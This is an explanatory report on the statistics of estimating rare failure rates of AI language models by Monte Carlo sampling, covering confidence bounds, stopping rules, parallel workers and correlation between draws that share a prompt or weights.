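# Estimating rare-failure rates of AI systems by parallel Monte Carlo sampling: independent and correlated draws

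## The quantity being estimated and what varies between trials

The failure rate of an AI system is the probability that a trial ends in failure, under a stated mix of prompts and settings. A trial is one run of the system on one prompt (the text it receives), scored as failure or no failure. Depending on the evaluation, a failure might be usable instructions for a scam or a made-up court case. To estimate the rate by Monte Carlo sampling, an evaluator runs many trials and divides the number of failures by the number of trials. Three failures in 1,000 trials give an estimate of 0.3%. OpenAI's alignment blog describes a count of this kind on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where one failure in 100,000 samples corresponds to a rate of 0.001%.

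In 1946 the mathematician Stanisław Ulam wanted to know the chance of winning a game of Canfield solitaire. He tried to calculate it by combinatorics, then wondered whether it would be more practical to lay out the cards a hundred times and count the wins. Evaluators of language models have a similar problem. In principle they could add up the probabilities of every output that would count as a failure, but there are far too many possible outputs, so they sample.

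Sampling is also easy to split across machines, or what programmers call "embarrassingly parallel", because no trial depends on the result of another. A thousand processors can each run 100 trials and return their counts of trials and failures to be added up.

Running trials in parallel does not make them independent. Two trials are independent if knowing the outcome of one would not change the odds for the other, and the textbook error bounds for a failure count assume that all the trials are independent. But all thousand processors load copies of the same model, and they often run it on the same prompts.

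### Why a rate of one in a million matters

If a model fails on one request in a million and receives a million requests a day, the expected number of failures is one a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives this calculation in a footnote, but also equates the expected number with the chance of at least one failure. That chance is lower, about 63% if the requests are independent, because some days have more than one failure and others have none. If failures are correlated, the average is still one a day, but there might be none for months and then a few hundred in an afternoon because many people happened to ask the same thing.

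A million requests a day is also small by current standards. OpenAI's *New economic analysis* reports that users send ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, a figure that the United Nations University article *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* dates to mid-2025. At one failure per million messages, that comes to 2,500 failures a day. The message count is probably higher now, since OpenAI has passed 1 billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

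If a system fails once in a million trials on average, an evaluation with 1,000 trials has only about one chance in a thousand of recording any failure. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and Gillman (2026) therefore expect behaviour that developers never saw in testing to become prominent once a model is in public use. To rule out rates this low, an evaluator needs either an enormous number of trials or a cleverer method, and in both cases needs to know how much information each trial provides.

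### How a language model produces an output

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training fixes the model's weights, which are often billions of numbers, and every copy of the model has the same weights. Given a prompt, the model uses them to compute a probability for every possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is", Canberra might get 97% and Sydney 2%. A sampling program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model, repeating this until the output is complete.

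The random picks come from a pseudorandom number generator, a program that starts from a value called the seed and produces a sequence of numbers with no visible pattern. This report calls the sequence a random stream. Two workers that start from the same seed get the same stream, which is a problem when their samples are meant to be separate.

Temperature controls how much randomness enters the choice of each token. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower values shift probability towards the tokens that are already most probable. At a temperature of zero, the model uses greedy decoding, always taking the most probable token. In theory, the same prompt then always produces the same output, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why outputs from commercial services still vary.

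Greedy decoding can miss many harmful outputs that sampling finds. Angell and colleagues gave five openly available models with safety training 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set. For each request they collected one greedy output and 10,000 outputs sampled at temperature 1. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy output on 1.6% of the requests, but at least one harmful sampled output on 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the corresponding shares were 0.3% and 17.9%. These are shares of requests, not failure rates, because a request that produced one harmful output in 10,000 counts towards the 74.0% as much as one that produced 5,000.

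A person, a program or another language model must also judge which outputs are failures. Angell and colleagues used a model trained for this purpose, which gives each output one of five scores from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. A threshold of 0.5 would have kept the measured failure rate the same or raised it, with no change in the model under test.

Judges also make mistakes, as the same team acknowledges, and even a small error rate matters when failures are rare. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless output in 10,000, and the mistakes were spread evenly across requests, about 63% of the requests would show at least one "harmful" output among 10,000 even if the model never failed. Only 17.9% of the requests showed a flag on Olmo's outputs, so the StrongREJECT judge must have been more reliable than this hypothetical one. Still, a measured failure rate is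 always a rate of judged failures. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to check a model judge against human judgements on a representative sample.

### Four things that can differ between trials

Once the judge is fixed, two trials can differ in their weights, prompts, random streams or the conditions under which a server runs the model.

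The weights differ only if somebody trains another model, but a small change in training can change the results substantially. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a training run and changed only the seed, which set the starting values of some added weights and the order of the training data. It tested the resulting models on one benchmark with greedy decoding, so any spread in the scores had to come from training. The usual error bar for a benchmark of 1,000 questions was ±3.4 percentage points, and the variation from retraining was roughly twice as large. This result concerns accuracy under one training recipe, and the same ratio may not hold for rare failures. But it does show that a thousand runs of one model all depend on a single training outcome, which could have been different.

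Prompts with similar meanings can have very different failure rates. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful output less than once in a million runs with the original wording, but about one time in five with the worst rewording. That rewording was not typical of the 25, but a user could easily have typed it.

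When an evaluator runs the same prompt through the same model again, only the random stream changes. The outputs diverge from the first token that the sampling program picks differently.

Serving conditions are the least visible source of variation. They include the hardware, the software, the numerical precision and how many other requests the server is handling. Computers round when they add numbers, so the order of addition can slightly change the result. Thinking Machines traces most of the variation at temperature zero to this effect. A busy server groups requests into batches of different sizes, the batch size affects the order of addition, and a tiny difference in a probability can change which token is chosen. The differences can also be larger. The International Network warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for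 instance because one stores the weights at lower precision to save money.

How much each source contributes depends on what the evaluator scores. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that the prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in the originality of creative output, the choice of model for 41% and repeated sampling for 11%. For fluency, another creativity score, the prompt accounted for only 4% and repeated sampling for 34%. Evaluators therefore have no general constant to apply to failures.

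A typical evaluation tests one model, with fixed weights, on a fixed list of prompts, running each prompt once or several times. The International Network recommends running each prompt several times to reduce uncertainty and measure the variation from sampling. Evaluators usually let the random stream vary. Liquid AI's *Evaluation Methodology*, for example, specifies a temperature of 0.6 and no fixed seed, so that each attempt is a separate sample. Sometimes evaluators cannot fix the seed. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) notes that OpenAI's programming interface has no seed setting for GPT-5.2 and that repeated runs at temperature 1 vary. An evaluator who reaches a model over the internet can record some serving conditions, such as the provider and the date, but cannot see how busy the server was.

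In the usual set-up, most of the variation between repeated runs of a prompt comes from the random stream, and some comes from the server. The weights are fixed, and the prompts are only as varied as the prompt list.

### Which failure rate

Whether that is enough variation depends on which failure rate the evaluation is meant to estimate. This target quantity could be the rate on one prompt, the average over a fixed list of prompts, or the average over all prompts of some kind, including those nobody has written yet. It could even be the rate for the next model trained with the same recipe.

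Published results often leave unclear which quantity is being estimated. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The agency compared 22 models and found that estimates of accuracy across the wider population have larger error margins, because they have to allow for the choice of questions. Two models may therefore differ clearly on the benchmark but not across the wider population.

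Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example of a model with no randomness. It answers 100 true-or-false questions the same way every time and gets 50 right. Repeating the test gives the same score, however many processors run it, but a fresh set of 100 questions from the same pool would typically shift the score by about five. The repeat runs therefore add nothing to what the first run showed about the pool. This wouldn't matter if the original 100 questions were the only ones of interest, as in a driving theory test whose questions are public.

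There is still a good argument for treating repeated runs as independent, because a language model keeps no memory between separate runs. A person remembers having answered a question, so their second attempt is not a fresh measurement. Wang considers the ability to draw independent answers to the same question a remarkable feature of these models, since researchers who study people or medical treatments can seldom do anything similar.

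If a model always fails on one prompt in a hundred and never fails on the rest, its failure rate over all prompts is 1%. An evaluator who picks one prompt at random and runs it 1,000 times has a 99% chance of recording no failures and a 1% chance of recording 1,000. Either result is correct for that prompt, but neither is close to the overall rate. If she instead ran 1,000 randomly chosen prompts once each, she would see about ten failures, which gives an estimate close to 1%.

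Real models fall somewhere between this case and the opposite one, in which every prompt carries the same small risk and the choice of prompts doesn't matter. Whether a thousand runs of one model count as a thousand independent trials therefore depends on the quantity being estimated as much as on the random numbers.

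## Error bounds for independent trials and for trials split across processors

Most of the textbook error bounds are easy to derive if the trials are independent and each fails with the same probability p. In this section's running example, an evaluator runs a million trials and sees either no failures or three.

### The spread of a failure count

Each trial scores 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. The average score is p. The average squared score is also p, because squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so it is p − p², or p(1 − p).

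The variances of independent trials add, so the number of failures in n trials has variance np(1 − p). The estimated failure rate is the number of failures divided by n, so its variance is np(1 − p)/n² = p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate.

Independence matters only in the step where the variances add. If the trials were correlated, the sum would need a covariance term for every pair of trials. A million trials make about 500 billion pairs, so even a very small correlation could add a lot to the total variance.

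For rare failures, the error should be judged relative to the true failure rate p. An error of one in 10,000 is tiny if the system fails in 10% of trials, but it is ten times the true rate if the system fails once in 100,000 trials. Dividing the standard error by p gives the relative standard error, √((1 − p)/(np)), which is about 1/√(np) when p is small. The relative standard error of a rare-failure estimate therefore depends mainly on np, the expected number of failures. A hundred expected failures give a relative standard error of about 10%, whether they come from a thousand trials or a billion.

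At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, 10 million trials produce 100 failures on average, and the estimate falls within 10% of the true rate only about two times in three. To raise that probability to 95%, 1.96 standard errors must be no more than 10% of the true rate, which takes about 384 expected failures, or 38 million trials.

A million trials of a system that fails three times per million would give a relative standard error of 58%, so the evaluator could easily see one failure or five.

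### What a run with no failures can rule out

Evaluations of rare failures often end with no failures observed. The estimated failure rate is then zero, and so is the standard error computed from it, which wrongly implies certainty that the system never fails.

A run with no failures is better summarized by an upper bound on the failure rate p, the highest rate that would not make such a run very unlikely. The probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After a million trials with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound is about 3 per million.

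Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from new keyhole operations. A surgeon with 100 good outcomes in a row can rule out only complication rates above about 3%. Eypasch and colleagues give the rule for samples larger than 30, where the approximation is good.

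The 95% describes how the method performs over many evaluations. If the true rate were above 3 per million, fewer than 5% of million-trial evaluations would have no failures. This is not the probability that the rate is below 3 per million, which would depend on what the evaluator believed beforehand. An evaluator who began by treating all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely would get a probability close to 95%, but that assumption gives even odds that a chatbot fails more than half the time, which few people believe.

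*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests in which people try to provoke harmful outputs. If the trials are approximately independent, 299 are needed to bring the chance of a clean result, meaning no failures, below 5% for a system that fails once in 100. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for that, but 520 clean trials barely distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000. Kaur calculates that the clean result is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate, so it is only weak evidence for the lower one. A million clean trials would easily distinguish those two rates, but they would distinguish rates of 0.5 and 0.25 per million about as poorly as 520 trials distinguish the first pair.

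The rule of three also sets a standard that good systems often fail to meet. To show that a system fails less than once per million trials, an evaluator needs 3 million trials without a failure. A system that fails once in 2 million trials is good enough, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 58 million. Evaluators who don't want to reject good systems therefore need a larger test that tolerates a few failures, and a bound that is valid when failures occur.

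### The Clopper-Pearson interval

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published such a method in 1934. It applies the reasoning behind the zero-failure bound to any number of failures, once to find an upper limit on the failure rate and once to find a lower limit.

If a million trials produce three failures, the estimated failure rate is 3 per million, with a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 8.8 per million. The upper limit is the rate at which there is a 2.5% chance of three or fewer failures, and the lower limit is the rate at which there is a 2.5% chance of three or more. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it because a count of three is more likely at a rate well above 3 per million than at one well below it.

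Software computes the limits from the beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. For k failures in n trials, the lower limit is the 2.5% point of the beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, and the upper limit is the 97.5% point of the beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. With no failures, the lower limit is zero.

The rule of three puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, while a two-sided 95% interval puts 2.5% on each. For zero failures, the upper bound is 3 per million one-sided and 3.7 two-sided. For three failures, it is 7.8 one-sided and 8.8 two-sided. An evaluator comparing two results should use the same kind of bound for both and choose it before seeing the counts.

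Statisticians call the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval exact because it contains the true rate in at least 95% of repeated evaluations, whatever that rate is. Failure counts are whole numbers, so the share can't be exactly 95% for every true rate. The method keeps the share from falling below 95% by using wider intervals, which usually puts it above 95%.

### How the usual formula fails

Most published error bars come from a simpler formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which implies that the average of many independent trials is approximately normally distributed. In the running example, the formula gives a faulty interval in both cases. With no failures, the interval runs from zero to zero. With three, it runs from −0.4 to 6.4 per million, but a failure rate can't be negative.

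Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how often such intervals contain the true value in small evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then computed intervals by several methods and counted how many contained the true rate, which is unknown for a real model. Repeating the experiment with five different seeds hardly changed the results.

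With 100 questions, 95% normal intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results thousands of times, also fell short of their stated confidence. Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. The Wilson score interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior came closest to their stated confidence. In simulations where questions came in related groups, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups matched its stated confidence at every size.

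The shortfall of 2.5 percentage points is an average over failure rates from 0 to 1, few of which were close to zero. The normal interval has far worse coverage near zero. If a system fails on 1% of trials and the evaluator runs 100, there is a 37% chance of seeing no failures. The interval then has no width and misses the true rate, so its coverage cannot be higher than 63%.

Bowyer and colleagues consider the normal approximation adequate for benchmarks with thousands of questions. That is reasonable for ordinary accuracy scores, but the approximation can be inaccurate for rare failures, because a large number of trials may still contain only a few. For a system with a true rate of 3 per million, a million trials give a normal interval with only about 80% coverage. Nearly all of the intervals that miss the true rate lie entirely below it, so the evaluator would think the system safer than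 it is.

The table compares the methods on the running example. All intervals are two-sided with a stated confidence of 95%, and rates are in failures per million trials. The last column gives the actual coverage if the true rate is 3 per million.

| Method | No failures | Three failures | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0 to 0 | −0.4 to 6.4 | 80% |
| Wilson score | 0 to 3.8 | 1.0 to 8.8 | 97% |
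| Clopper-Pearson | 0 to 3.7 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 99% |
| Hoeffding | 0 to 1,358 | 0 to 1,361 | nearly 100% |

The Wilson interval contains every rate p for which the observed count would lie within 1.96 standard errors of the count expected under p. It calculates the standard error from p instead of from the estimate, so the interval still has width when the estimate is zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend it over Clopper-Pearson because it is narrower, but it can lie entirely above the true failure rate when that rate is very low. If an evaluation's expected number of failures is only 0.17, about 16% of evaluations will still record at least one, and their Wilson intervals will all be too high. For an evaluator who only needs an upper limit, the two methods are almost interchangeable.

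### Hoeffding and Chernoff bounds

The last row of the table comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is popular in computer science because it is simple and holds for any number of trials. The probability that the estimate is off by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). For a million trials and 95% confidence, this gives an error of about ±0.0014, or 1,358 per million. An evaluator who saw no failures could conclude only that the rate is below roughly 1 in 700, which is too loose a bound to be useful for rare failures.

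Hoeffding's inequality is so loose here because it does not depend on p. It has to hold even for a system that fails half the time, where each trial has a variance of 0.25, and the variance for a rare failure is much smaller. Wu and Kawai (2025), in *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods*, note that a sample size based on the inequality can be conservative when p is small. Reaching ±3 per million this way would take about 200 billion trials.

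Multiplicative Chernoff bounds do better because they measure the error as a fraction of p. In one common version, the probability that the estimate differs from p by more than εp is at most 2 exp(−npε²/3), for ε up to 1. This bound depends on the number of trials n only through np, the expected number of failures, as does the relative standard error.

The bound for undershooting alone is exp(−npε²/2). Seeing no failures means undershooting by 100%, so ε = 1 and the bound becomes exp(−np/2). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives np ≈ 6, or an upper limit of 6 per million in the running example. This is twice the exact limit but more than 200 times smaller than Hoeffding's. With three failures, the same method gives an upper limit of 12.7 per million, compared with 8.8 from Clopper-Pearson.

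For a plain count of failures, there is little reason to use either inequality once the results are in, since a computer can find the Clopper-Pearson interval instantly. The inequalities are more useful for estimating the average of a judge's graded scores between 0 and 1, because the binomial formulas no longer apply. They also help in planning the number of trials. Pradhan and Dagum (2013), in *Optimal Monte Carlo Estimation of Belief Network Inference*, give 4 ln(2/δ)/(pε²) as a sufficient number for a relative error of ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10% error, 95% confidence and a rate of 1 in 100,000, this is 148 million trials, almost four times the 38 million from the normal approximation. The larger number gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the normal approximation being accurate.

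But the formula depends on p, which is what the evaluator is trying to estimate. Chen (2007), in *Inverse Sampling for Nonasymptotic Sequential Estimation of Bounded Variable Means*, points out that if nothing is known about how small p might be, no fixed number of trials can guarantee a given relative error. For example, ten million trials are plenty for a rate of 1 in 10,000 but far too few for 1 in 10 million.

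### Stopping after a fixed number of failures

An evaluator can avoid this problem by fixing the number of failures in advance instead of the number of trials. The evaluator runs trials until the k-th failure, then divides k − 1 by one less than the total number of trials. This gives an estimate of the failure rate that is correct on average.

*Tight relative estimation in the mean of Bernoulli random variables* (Huber, 2022) shows why running trials until k failures occur controls relative error. If each trial fails with probability p, the wait from one failure to the next averages 1/p trials, with a standard deviation of almost the same size. Averaging k waits divides the standard deviation by √k, so the relative error is about 1/√k whatever p is. With k = 100, it is about 10% both for a system that fails once in a thousand trials and for one that fails once in a million, though the second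 needs about a thousand times as many trials.

Paul Dagum, Richard Karp, Michael Luby and Sheldon Ross turned this idea into a stopping rule with a guaranteed error bound. The evaluator picks a relative error ε and a maximum probability δ of exceeding it, then runs trials until the number of failures reaches at least 1 + 4(e − 2)(1 + ε) ln(2/δ)/ε², where e is about 2.718. The number of failures divided by the number of trials is then within a fraction ε of the true rate with probability greater than 1 − δ. For 10% error and 95% confidence, the evaluator can stop at 1,167 failures. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, that takes about 117 million trials on average.

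Chen argues that the original proof of this rule has a gap, but also proves that the threshold is high enough. It is higher than necessary, because Chen's formula gives a threshold of 839 failures for the same guarantee.

An earlier paper by the same Huber, *An unbiased estimate for the probability of heads on a coin* (2013), gives a method that reduces the number further. The evaluator draws a random waiting time with an average of 1 for each trial and adds up these times until the k-th failure. The estimate is k − 1 divided by the total. The total is close to the number of trials, so the estimate is close to the ordinary one. The added randomness makes the distribution of the relative error exactly the same for every p, so the evaluator can look up the required k. For 10% error and 95% confidence, 388 failures are enough, which takes about 39 million trials at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000.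 Huber calculates that at a rate of 1 in 100, the method needs only 2.5% more trials on average than a fixed-size test planned by someone who already knew p.

Under all of these rules, the evaluation never ends if the system never fails, and at a failure rate of 3 per million, even 388 failures would take about 129 million trials. To avoid this, an evaluator can set a maximum number of trials. If the run reaches that maximum with fewer than k failures, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit for that number of trials still holds.

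Evaluators also have to choose the stopping rule before they start. Wu and Kawai warn against arbitrary stopping, especially when the experimenter can decide to resume later. Someone who watches the count and stops when the rate looks low will tend to report a rate that is too low, and none of the bounds above account for this.

### A hundred workers or one

Suppose the million trials are split across 100 workers, with 10,000 trials each. Each worker's estimate has variance p(1 − p)/10,000. Averaging 100 independent estimates divides the variance by 100, which gives p(1 − p)/1,000,000, the same variance as when one worker runs all million trials.

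The zero-failure bound also stays the same. Each worker records no failures with probability (1 − p)^10,000, so all 100 record none with the 100th power of that probability, or (1 − p)^1,000,000. More generally, the total number of failures follows the same binomial distribution however the evaluator divides the trials, so zero failures still give an upper bound of 3 per million, and three failures still give an interval of 0.6 to 8.8 per million.

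Splitting the trials across workers changes only the running time. If a trial takes five seconds, one worker needs 58 days to run a million of them and 100 workers need about 14 hours. An evaluator could instead use the 100 workers for 58 days to run 100 million trials, which would make the variance 100 times smaller. That reduction would come from the extra trials, and a single worker could achieve it in about 16 years.

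The workers have to combine their counts rather than their bounds. A worker with 10,000 failure-free trials gives an upper bound of 3 per 10,000, or 300 per million. Averaging 100 of these bounds still gives 300 per million, a hundred times higher than the bound from the pooled data. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes a similar point about the rule of three, warning that the pessimism compounds when people combine probabilities derived from it. Adding the counts also weights the workers correctly when some finish more trials than others.

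Workers' results can look inconsistent even when nothing is wrong. If there are three failures in total, the chance that they fall on three different workers is 97%. The estimated rate would then be 1 in 10,000 on each of those three workers and zero on the other 97.

Pooling works only if the evaluator never drops a result for a reason connected to its outcome. A time limit that cuts off slow trials can break this condition, and so does repeating the whole evaluation until it comes out well. A system with a true failure rate of 3 per million has a 5% chance of completing a million trials without a failure, so an evaluator who starts again after every failure has a better than even chance of getting a failure-free evaluation within 14 attempts. A valid calculation would include all the trials from all the attempts.

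A rule that stops after k failures can bias the estimated failure rate when many workers run at once. If failing outputs take longer to produce than harmless ones, the first trials to finish will contain too few failures. The evaluator can avoid this by numbering the trials before they start and counting them in that order, waiting for any earlier trial that is still running.

The workers also need to have the same failure rate. Suppose half of them run a lower-precision copy of the model, which fails 6 times per million trials, while the other half run the original, which never fails. The pooled estimate will be around 3 per million, and the bounds will still be valid for that average. But users will get one version or the other, and neither has that failure rate.

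Each worker needs its own independent random stream. If all 100 workers started from the same seed and ran the same prompts in the same way, they could produce 100 copies of the same 10,000 trials. The evaluator would then have a million results, but even if none were failures, they would only justify an upper bound of 3 per 10,000 on the failure rate.

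## When draws from one model are independent and when they are correlated

Workers with separate random streams still share the same weights, and often the same prompts. Listing everything that determines a trial's result helps show how this sharing affects the error bounds.

Let w be the model's weights, x the prompt, and U all the random numbers a worker uses during the trial. Together they determine the output, which a judge then scores by a fixed rule. The result is therefore a function f(w, x, U) that equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Serving conditions such as batch size also have a small effect, and it is simplest to count them as part of U.

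### Same weights, same prompt, fresh random numbers

Suppose first that w and x are fixed. The failure rate p(w, x) is the probability that U takes a value for which f equals 1. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) writes the same quantity as the total probability of all completions that count as failures.

When two trials use independent random numbers U₁ and U₂, the first result depends only on U₁ and the second only on U₂, because w and x are constants. Since U₁ and U₂ are independent, both trials fail with probability p(w, x)². Probabilities multiply in the same way for any combination of results in any number of trials. The trials are therefore independent, each with failure rate p(w, x), so the number of failures follows the binomial distribution and every bound in the previous section holds.

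Shared weights do not invalidate the bounds for that model on that prompt. A thousand rolls of one die are independent even though they all use the same die. If the die is loaded, the bias is the same for every roll, and that bias is what the experimenter is trying to measure. But the rolls don't reveal much about other dice, and draws from one model on one prompt likewise don't reveal much about other models or prompts.

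Statisticians call this conditional independence because the trials are independent once w and x are fixed. If either is uncertain, the trials that share it become correlated.

### Sharing a randomly chosen prompt

Suppose the evaluator keeps the model fixed but picks the prompt at random from a large population. Some prompts are riskier than others, so the failure probability p is now random. Its average, μ, is the failure rate over the whole population. The evaluator runs the chosen prompt twice and gets results Y₁ and Y₂.

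For a given prompt, both trials fail with probability p², so over all prompts they both fail with probability E[p²], the average of p². The covariance is

Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = E[Y₁Y₂] − E[Y₁]E[Y₂] = E[p²] − μ² = Var(p).

The covariance of two trials that share a prompt is therefore the variance of the failure rate across prompts, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only if all prompts have the same failure rate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which estimates error rates near 1 in 100,000, reports that failure rates differ between prompts because failures follow systematic patterns.

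Dividing the covariance by the variance of a single trial gives the intraclass correlation, ρ = Var(p)/(μ(1 − μ)). It is 0 if every prompt has the same failure rate and 1 if every prompt either always fails or never does. If a prompt fails on one trial, the probability that it fails on a second is μ + ρ(1 − μ), which is close to ρ when μ is tiny. For example, if ρ is 0.1 and failures are rare, a prompt that has failed once has about a 10% chance of failing on the next run.

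The same algebra applies whichever part is random. For example, if the weights are random and the trials share them, the covariance between two trials is the variance of the failure rate across possible weights.

### De Finetti's theorem

The same two trials can be both independent and correlated. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked out how the two properties are connected in the 1930s. He began with exchangeable trials, meaning that the probability of a sequence of results depends only on how many failures it contains, not on their order. Trials are exchangeable for an evaluator who repeatedly runs a prompt of unknown risk, because she has no reason to expect the failures to come early rather than late.

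De Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence of failures and non-failures is a mixture of independent sequences. Such a sequence behaves as if someone first drew a failure rate p from some distribution and then ran independent trials at that rate. The probability of a particular sequence with k failures in n trials is the average of p^k(1 − p)^(n−k) over that distribution.

Trials with the same failure probability p are independent for an evaluator who knows p, so past results don't change their prediction for the next trial. For an evaluator who doesn't know p, the same trials are correlated, because each result is evidence about p and therefore about the next trial.

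The theorem applies only to sequences that could continue indefinitely. Suppose a list has two prompts, one that always fails and one that never does, and the evaluator runs each once in random order. The two results are exchangeable, but if the first is a failure, the second can't be, so they are negatively correlated. No mixture of independent trials produces a negative correlation. Repeated runs of a model on one prompt meet the theorem's condition, since the evaluator could always run another. The example also shows that running every prompt on a list can give a more precise result than drawing prompts from it at random.

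### One prompt, or a fixed list

If the target quantity is the failure rate on one prompt, the binomial bounds apply without any change. For a fixed list of K prompts, the target is their average rate p̄. Suppose the evaluator runs each prompt m times, for a total of n = Km trials. All the prompts are known and fixed, so the trials are still independent, but they no longer have the same failure rate. A trial on prompt i has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Averaged over the list, this is p̄(1 − p̄) − V, where V is the variance of the rates within the list. The variance of the estimate is therefore

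[p̄(1 − p̄) − V]/n.

The ordinary binomial formula leaves out V, so if anything it gives too large a variance. In the extreme case, Wang's model without randomness, the formula gives a standard error of five percentage points even though the score never changes.

The rule of three is also safe here. It assumes that every prompt has the same failure rate, and for a given average rate, unequal rates make a run with no failures less likely.

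The proof is harder when at least one trial fails. Mattner and Tasto (2014), in *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities*, showed that the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval still contains the average rate at least as often as it should, at any confidence level of 50% or more. They also found that several earlier papers wrongly claimed the same for one-sided limits, though the error is tiny. The 95% upper limit needs correcting only if all the trials but one fail, which hardly matters for rare failures. The 95% lower limit needs correcting only if exactly one trial fails. For one failure in a million trials, it should be 0.0500 per million instead of 0.0513.

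A low average failure rate over a list of prompts can conceal a high rate on one of them. If an evaluator runs each of 100 prompts 10,000 times and sees no failures, the average rate is below 3 per million with 95% confidence, but a single prompt could still have a rate of 300 per million if the other 99 never fail. The average also gives each prompt equal weight. If users send one prompt far more often than the rest, the evaluator should use a weighted average, and these bounds no longer apply directly.

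### A population of prompts

Evaluators usually care about more than the prompts they wrote. For programs that classify texts written by several people, Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, suggests asking whether anyone will apply the program to texts from outside the group that supplied the test data. If so, the people in the test are a sample, and the error bars should allow for the choice of people. Similarly, chatbot users will nearly always write prompts that were not in the test, so the error bars should allow for the choice of prompts.

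Suppose the evaluator draws K prompts at random from the population and runs each m times. The number of failures on one prompt is a sum of m results, each with variance μ(1 − μ). There are m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different trials, each with covariance ρμ(1 − μ). The variance of the sum is

mμ(1 − μ) + m(m − 1)ρμ(1 − μ) = mμ(1 − μ)[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Different prompts are independent draws, so the evaluator can add their variances and divide by (Km)². The variance of the estimated failure rate is

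[μ(1 − μ)/(Km)] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the variance that Km independent trials would give. The second is the design effect, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965 for polls that interview several people in each neighbourhood. The effective sample size is the number of trials divided by the design effect, Km/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. With one draw per prompt, the design effect is 1 whatever ρ is, and the trials are independent even though they all use the same weights.

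As m grows, the effective sample size approaches but never exceeds K/ρ. With ρ = 0.1, a hundred prompts are equivalent to at most 1,000 independent trials, however many times the evaluator runs each one. Zhang and Martinez (2025) encountered this limit in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* when they asked language models to grade the same answer ten times. On their main benchmark, the ten ratings were equivalent to fewer than two independent ones, and under their statistical model no number of extra ratings would have raised that above two.

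*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, gives a less extreme example. It had 2,400 responses, an average of 20 per prompt, with an intraclass correlation of 0.258. The design effect was 5.90, so the responses were equivalent to 407 independent ones. With about 120 prompts, that number could not exceed 465 however many times each prompt was run, so another 20 runs per prompt would have added very little.

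Solving the formula for m shows that an effective sample size of n₀ takes m = n₀(1 − ρ)/(K − n₀ρ) draws per prompt, which is possible only if the number of prompts, K, is greater than n₀ρ. Matching a million independent trials when ρ is 0.1 therefore takes more than 100,000 different prompts. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for people's preferences between chatbots. The correlation made almost no difference in its data from the Arena website, where visitors write their own prompts and hardly any prompt appears twice.

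If every trial costs the same, it is best to use each prompt once. But a new prompt may cost more than a new draw, for instance if an expert has to write it. If a prompt costs c times as much as a draw, the variance for a given budget is lowest with m = √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ) draws per prompt. With c = 100 and ρ = 0.1, m is 30.

### Greedy decoding

Greedy decoding gives ρ = 1, apart from small variations in commercial services. Each prompt either always fails or never fails, so the effective sample size is K, the number of prompts, no matter how many draws there are.

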